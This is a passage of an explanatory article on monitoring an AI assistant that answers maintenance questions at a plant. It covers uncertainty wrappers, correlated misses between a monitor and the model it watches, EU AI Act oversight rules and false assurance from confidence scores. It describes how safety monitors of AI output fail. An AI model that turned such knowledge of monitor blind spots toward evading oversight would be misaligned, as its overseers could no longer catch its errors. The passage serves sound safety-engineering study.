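The engineers first write down the operating conditions under which their evidence applies. For the plant, these might be that the question is about a pump on the equipment list, the prompt includes the current manual pages, and the answer is a single figure. The software should hold anything outside these conditions regardless of its score, because nobody has tested what the score means there.

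They also need a safe fallback. Stopping is usually safe for a train, but not for an aircraft in flight. Holding a torque value for review is normally safe because the pump is off during the repair. But if the technician is trying to stop a chemical leak, waiting an hour for the review may be more dangerous than using a slightly wrong torque. The fallback for urgent work should therefore be an engineer on call, with the manual page already open.

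Finally, they look for evidence that the monitor doesn't fail for the same reason as the component it watches. Two sensors on one power supply can fail together, and so can an assistant and a judge that read the same withdrawn manual page. The plant can test for this by putting withdrawn pages, wrong units and confusing bolt names into a test system, then counting how many wrong answers get past the monitor.

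An uncertainty monitor falls short of the Simplex design because the scorer that triggers its simple fallback is often another neural network. Engineers can test that network, but they can't verify it as thoroughly as a few lines of control code.

### Fraunhofer's uncertainty wrapper

Michael Kläs and Lena Sembach of Fraunhofer IESE, a German software-engineering institute, described an earlier monitor of this kind in 2019. Their uncertainty wrapper treats the model as a black box and separates three sources of error: the model's imperfect fit to its task, poor-quality input, and use outside the conditions it was tested for.

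Rain, darkness or a dirty lens might reduce the quality of the input to a camera system that reads traffic signs. The developers choose factors that the system can measure while it runs. A decision tree uses those factors to divide labelled test cases into groups with different error rates. For each group, the wrapper computes an upper limit on the error rate at a chosen level of confidence.

At the plant, one group might contain answers taken from clean digital pages and another those from poor scans. If 3 of 600 answers in the first group are wrong, the error rate is below 1.3% with 95% confidence. If 12 of 200 are wrong in the second, the limit is 9.6%. A second part of the wrapper estimates the chance that a question falls outside the tested conditions. If the plant assumes that every such answer is wrong, it can combine the two estimates as

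$$\text{confidence} = (1 - u_{\text{scope}})(1 - u_{\text{quality}})$$

Suppose a technician asks about a pump that may belong to the newly installed line. The page is clean and digital, but there is a 10% chance that the question is outside the tested conditions. The confidence is 0.90 × 0.987 = 0.89, which is below the plant's threshold of 0.95, so the plant holds the answer. A consistency score could have been 1.0 if the assistant kept quoting the old pump's manual.

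This approach is limited because it gives every answer in a group the same quality estimate. If the answers 85 and 65 both come from clean digital pages, the wrapper's estimates don't show which is right. The wrapper would work best alongside a score that depends on the answer itself.

### Why two layers can miss the same errors

If two layers each miss 10% of errors, more than 1% will get past both when errors missed by one layer are more likely to be missed by the other. Multiplying the two rates to get 1% is correct only if the layers miss errors independently.

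Suppose 90% of errors are easy to catch and 10% are hard. Each layer misses 4% of the easy ones and 64% of the hard ones, which averages out at 10%. Even if the layers never influence each other, the share that both miss is

$$0.9 \times 0.04^2 + 0.1 \times 0.64^2 = 0.042$$

Of the plant's 500 daily errors, 21 would get past both layers instead of the expected 5. Almost all of them would be hard errors, such as figures copied from withdrawn pages.

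Separately written programs can fail on the same inputs, and people and AI can have trouble with the same cases. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected if their failures were independent. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that examiners who wrongly changed their decision after bad AI guidance tended to be less confident, and that the AI's assessment was often unstable in the same cases.

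The multiplication also assumes that both layers check every answer. When engineers see only what the monitor holds, the misses add up. If the monitor misses 10% of errors and the engineers miss 10% of those it holds, the total is

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.10 = 0.19$$

The combined system misses 19% of errors, almost twice as many as the monitor alone, but the monitor alone would only flag errors, so someone would still have to correct them. A check that runs on every answer, such as comparing the page's revision number with the plant's register, can reduce the total number of missed errors because it also covers the answers the monitor would release.

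The plant should test both layers on the same labelled answers and count the errors that get past both. Multiplying the miss rates from separate tests would assume that the layers miss errors independently, which the plant still needs to establish.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets rules for human oversight in Article 14 and for accuracy in Article 15. These rules cover only systems that the act classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their starting dates, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. They generally apply to a system already on the market by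 then only if its design later changes significantly.

The plant's assistant may not be high-risk. Under the amending regulation, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that only assist users or make work more efficient don't qualify. A scorer sold to prevent injuries could therefore have a safety function even if the assistant it monitors does not. For machinery, the Commission must write separate AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028.

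The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 15* adds that these systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and maintain it throughout their life. A confidence score would help with only some of these duties:

| Requirement | What a confidence score contributes | What else is necessary |
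|---|---|---|
| People understand the system's limits | A warning about some answers | Tested error rates for each type of question |
| People stay aware of over-reliance | Little, and a high score may encourage it | Training and careful screen design |
| People interpret the output correctly | Useful help if the score is calibrated | An explanation of what the score means |
| People can override or stop the system | Nothing | Working controls and the authority to use them |
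| Instructions declare the system's accuracy | Nothing by itself | Results from a representative test |
| The system withstands errors and faults | Some protection if the monitor fails independently | A tested fallback |

A confidence score alone could not meet the requirements of either article. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from another Fraunhofer institute, calls for documented accuracy, error rates and limits, along with reports from robustness tests. The plant would already have much of this evidence if it had tested its monitor properly.

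The law may also expect too much of human overseers. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause over-reliance. A provider can warn engineers about over-reliance in the manual, but the plant decides how many answers they must review per hour.

### Protection and false assurance

The strongest argument for using an imperfect monitor is that there is often no other check. The plant's assistant gives technicians 500 wrong answers a day without the monitor and 100 with it. Suppose technicians question 30% of wrong answers because something looks odd. They would then act on 350 wrong answers a day without the monitor and 70 with it. Even if the monitor made them stop questioning answers, they would act on 100, which is still fewer than 350.

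By this reasoning, a monitor increases the total number of errors only if it misses a larger share than the technicians used to. The fracture study supports the general point, since doctors missed 22% fewer fractures when they used an AI that sometimes misled them.

One type of error can get worse without this showing in the totals. Suppose ten of the daily errors come from withdrawn manual pages and the monitor gives all ten a high score. Technicians who remembered the correct torque might previously have questioned three of them. If they now trust the page because they see a score of 0.97, they will act on all ten. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) shows how this could happen. After several rounds with a helpful assistant, the researchers secretly replaced it with one that gave wrong answers. Accuracy fell to about 20% among people who had not watched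 the relevant part of the video, but their confidence hardly changed.

False assurance can also change what a company allows the assistant to do, which may be the more serious risk. Before it had a monitor, the plant might have barred the assistant from answering torque questions. If managers trust the monitor enough to allow 1,000 of these questions a day, about 50 answers will be wrong and the monitor will miss 10 of them. That is safer than before only if technicians got more than 1% of the values wrong when they looked them up themselves. Managers may also offer human review as a safeguard, but the researcher Johannes Walter warns in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

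If technicians already rely on the assistant for a task, adding a monitor will probably reduce harm, as long as the existing checks stay in place. A monitor is a much weaker reason to give the assistant a dangerous task that people currently do without it. The plant would first need to know how often those people make mistakes.

The plant can also test whether the scores make technicians less careful. In a training exercise, two groups would receive the same answers, including a few deliberately wrong ones, but only one group would see the scores. If the group with scores questioned 10% of the wrong answers and the group without them questioned 30%, the plant should keep the monitor but hide its scores from technicians.
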